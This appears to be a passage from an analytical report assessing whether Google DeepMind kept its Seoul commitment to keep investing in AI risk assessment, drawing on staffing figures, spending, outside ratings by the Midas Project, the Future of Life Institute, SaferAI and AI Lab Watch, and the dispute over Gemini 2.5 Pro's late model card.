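The best staffing figures come from an August 2024 post by Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Anca Dragan, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They wrote that the laboratory's AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together, those rates mean that the team almost doubled in about 20 months. Shah added in a comment that it had 30 to 50 people, depending on whom one counted, excluding other safety staff such as those working on present-day harms.

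Most of that growth came before Seoul or within three months of it, so it shows little about whether Google kept investing afterwards. No comparable figure appears to exist for 2025 or 2026. According to iXBT, Google planned to move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks out of DeepMind in September 2026. The 2024 figure covers a different group, which includes researchers who study, for instance, how neural networks work internally, so comparing the two numbers does not show how much the team grew.

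The planned move also reverses the reasoning behind an earlier one. In April 2024, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that the company's Responsible AI teams would move from its research division into DeepMind to be closer to where Google builds its models. By that reasoning, moving safety staff further from the models in 2026 could hurt their work, and Google needs to explain why it would not. The move might make them more independent of the people who build the models, but a public policy department has commercial and political interests of its own.

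Even a reliable headcount would need to be compared with the size of the rest of the company. Suppose that a safety team grows by 37%, from 40 people to 55, while the staff building models grow from 1,000 to 2,000. The safety team has fallen from 4% of the number of model builders to less than 3%, and each member has more work to check. Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes its total number of employees, which fell from about 190,000 at the end of 2022 to about 183,000 a year later, so the safety team grew while Alphabet shrank. That comparison is too favorable to Google, because the total includes advertising sales staff and many others who don't work on Gemini. Google publishes no regular count of the people who build its models.

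The number of models gives a rough idea of the testing workload. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 entries for Gemini models dated between February and early November 2026, compared with ten for all of 2025. Many are small models, or audio or image models, that need much less testing than Argon, and each date is that of the latest update. Still, a safety staff of constant size would probably have had less time for each model in 2026.

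Spending is even less clear, because Alphabet's annual report has no separate line for AI safety. The company reported research and development costs of about $49 billion for 2024. One of the few public sums is a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, which Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced in October 2023, before the Seoul commitments. Even if Google had paid for all of it, it would have been about 0.02% of Alphabet's research and development costs for 2024.

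## How the Seoul Tracker and other raters judged Google

### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project launched its Seoul Tracker on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit, and graded the sixteen original signatories on five components of their promise. No company got higher than a B-, and six got an F. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, fell short on at least one component, according to The Midas Project's press release. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gave a finer breakdown in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025): six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

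Google was probably one of the six that passed. The press release doesn't name it among the companies that failed, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists its overall result as "Fulfilled". The only letter grade in the press release is Anthropic's B-, which was the highest, so Google's was no higher. The Midas Project therefore thought a company could keep all its promises but do so in a mediocre way.

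The press release doesn't include a verdict on Google's continued investment. We can't infer one from the overall result, because the release doesn't list the five components or explain what a company had to do to pass each. Continued investment may well have been one of them, since the number matches commitments I to V. Google had also published version 2.0 of the Framework only six days earlier, so The Midas Project could judge the new text but could hardly judge whether Google was following it.

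The Midas Project credited Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with addressing dangers that experts had warned about, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy and deceptive alignment. Google had just removed its separate autonomy domain, so it only partly deserves that credit. The main criticism was that every company's risk thresholds were vague and incomplete.

Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, told readers not to take the grades too seriously and called the tracker "one opinionated take". He judged the policies mainly as written, and looked at implementation where he had evidence of it. He had hoped companies would compete to have the best policy, but found that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

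A sentence in version 2.0 made Google's adoption of its own protocols depend on what other companies did. Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed a clause in the Seoul commitments that let companies drop their promises if others were doing worse (there is none). Google deleted the sentence seven months later, so the Framework is now better on this point than the version he graded.

### Four grades from the Future of Life Institute

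The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has graded Google DeepMind four times. The overall grade rose from D+ in December 2024 to C- in summer 2025 and C in winter 2025, and stayed there in July 2026. Google ranked third in the last three editions, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Between the last two editions, its score fell from 2.08 to 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and a further drop of 0.02 would have lowered its grade to C-.

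The overall grade is a poor guide to commitment V because it averages six equally weighted domains, which cover topics including watermarking, user privacy and military contracts. In risk assessment, the domain closest to the commitment, Google rose from C- in summer 2025 to C+ a year later, which is the best sign of improvement in any of these ratings.

Seven outside experts received evidence on nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and gave each company a letter grade in every domain they covered. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. One of the 37 indicators is adherence to the Seoul commitments, but the institute defines this as keeping pledges to develop safety frameworks, so it has little to do with continued investment in risk assessment.

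The experts put Google slightly behind the two leaders in risk assessment because its model cards were less detailed. They also found "no formal audit" of its evaluations, and noted that Google and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, which makes those testers less independent. One expert thought the whole industry defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and did not discuss how it chose which risks to test for.

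The institute also makes the criticism that no company ran human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, on the models it graded. This seems to conflict with its own evidence on Gemini, which includes preliminary results from such a trial, run in a real laboratory by an outside firm, Panoplia Laboratories. Both can be true if the trial used an earlier model. Even then, Google would deserve some credit for it, because laboratory work depends on hands-on skills that written tests measure poorly. The institute's summary of the experts' comments doesn't mention the trial.

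The evidence sheets are more useful than the grades for judging commitment V because they document an improvement in a test that a C+ doesn't show. They describe two versions of a Google cybersecurity benchmark. The first has 50 challenges in four skill areas. The second has harder challenges that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks, and it covers all seven attack types that Google's researchers had identified in March 2025. This is the kind of improvement the Seoul signatories promised.

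The same sheets include a finding against Google, which kept modifying Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version they had tested. Google disclosed and described the changes, but the results apply to the released model only if those changes did not affect its dangerous capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2025) found that Google was one of only three companies that reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities. But one reviewer on its panel complained of the industry's "minimal overall investment in external 3rd party evaluations". The reviewer did not say how much Google or any other company spent, so the complaint is an impression drawn from what the companies had published.

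### The charge of weakened pledges

The 2026 panel gave Google a C for safety frameworks. The experts liked how Google tied its security levels to RAND's but could not tell which body inside the company had the authority to stop a deployment. They recommended that Google appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit.

Their most serious charge was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. One expert judged that Google had in effect voided the pledge in earlier versions of the Framework. The charge is basically right, though it slightly overstates the original pledge, which was never absolute.

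The panel also objected that all the developers excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones. This has been less true of Google since version 3.0. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause, but the institute says such offers from company leaders all depend on several companies, in both the United States and China, stopping at once under terms everyone can verify.

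A weaker promise to stop is mainly a problem under commitment IV, because Google could delete the promise while improving its tests. In practice, though, better tests are less useful if nothing obliges the company to act on the results.

The grades may reflect the raters' own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share that concern, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. A less concerned panel might have given Google a B. But the panel hardly changed between the last two editions, so its views affect the level of the grades more than the trend.

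A larger weakness is that the experts rely mostly on what companies publish. The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the July grade doesn't reflect the Argon report, the news of Gemini's break-ins or the planned transfer of risk assessors out of DeepMind.

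### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the text of twelve companies' frameworks in 2025. Its 65 weighted criteria, based on established risk management in AI and other industries, covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees can see exactly where.

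Google scored 20%, compared with 35% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored just over 50%. Google could therefore have more than doubled its score by copying existing practices, which weakens the excuse that the science is too young. That excuse better explains why the combined best practices would not have scored higher.

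Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME in July 2025 that Google scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because it made few firm commitments in its policies. Google could still be keeping commitment V quite well, since its researchers can build better tests for years without the company adding binding commitments to the Framework. Such work earns little credit under SaferAI's method.

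TIME also reported that Google's score was lower than in SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, but SaferAI had changed its method in between, so the two scores are not really comparable. The 20% was for version 2.0 of the Framework. A score for version 3.1 could be higher or lower, since Google has added safety cases for internal use and a lower tier of thresholds but has removed most of its numbers. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, so the 20% describes Google's text as of 2025.

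AI Lab Watch, a website where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman rated companies' work on extreme risks, is even more out of date. He last updated it on 15 September 2025, a week before Google published version 3.0.

These ratings are less independent than they appear. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the underlying evidence, and it used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research for another domain. The institute's experts did their own scoring, but if SaferAI and the institute both conclude that Google's thresholds are vague, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two fully independent opinions would be.

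### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The accusation over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card did not come from a rating. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, and on 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune noted in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) that there was still no report a week later.

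Criticism continued after Google published a short card in mid-April. Nolan reported that one AI governance expert had called it "meager" and "worrisome". In their August letter, the British lawmakers described the delay as "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing.

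Google then told TIME that it had given the UK institute access to the model, but only after release. This is arguably worse than the late card, because government testers who find a danger after release can prompt a company to add safeguards but can't influence the decision to release. Google told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting.

The case against Google is stronger on some commitments than on others. Commitment I requires companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. Companies should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to them. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* therefore accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of this commitment. Commitment VII requires transparency but sets no deadline, so a three-week delay is poor practice but not a clear breach. Google's position is weakest on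 commitment VIII, which covers the role of outsiders, because in April it would not say whether any government had tested the model.

The dispute relates only indirectly to commitment V, but the delay suggests that, at the time, Google did not require a finished public account of a model's risks before releasing it. Google did better that November, when it published a separate report on severe risks in the same month it released Gemini 3 Pro.

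### Why the verdicts differ

The raters measured different things, so a probable pass, a 20% and a C can all be fair descriptions of Google. The Midas Project looked largely at whether Google had published a policy with the promised parts. SaferAI graded how precise and demanding the policy was. Stein-Perlman focused more on what companies did, and the Future of Life Institute asked experts for an overall opinion of policy and practice.

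A good but unpublished test from Google's internal safety research would not affect any of these results. If Google described the test in a model report, the institute's experts might raise the company's risk assessment grade, but SaferAI's score would stay the same until Google added a related commitment to the Framework.

The measures also differ in how well they register change, which is what commitment V is about. Once a company has published a policy, it continues to pass that test even if it later neglects the policy. The quality of the text can change only when Google revises it. Disclosed practice is the most useful of these measures because Google adds to the record with each major model, although a fuller report may reflect more openness rather than better testing.

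Expert opinion can change for reasons that have nothing to do with Google. The institute's experts grade against an absolute standard of adequate safety, and what counts as adequate presumably rises as models become more dangerous. If Google's tests improved at the same rate, its grade would stay at C even though it was keeping commitment V. The institute could avoid much of this problem by giving its experts the 2024 and 2026 evidence sheets on Google, with dates and model names removed, and asking which showed better risk assessment.
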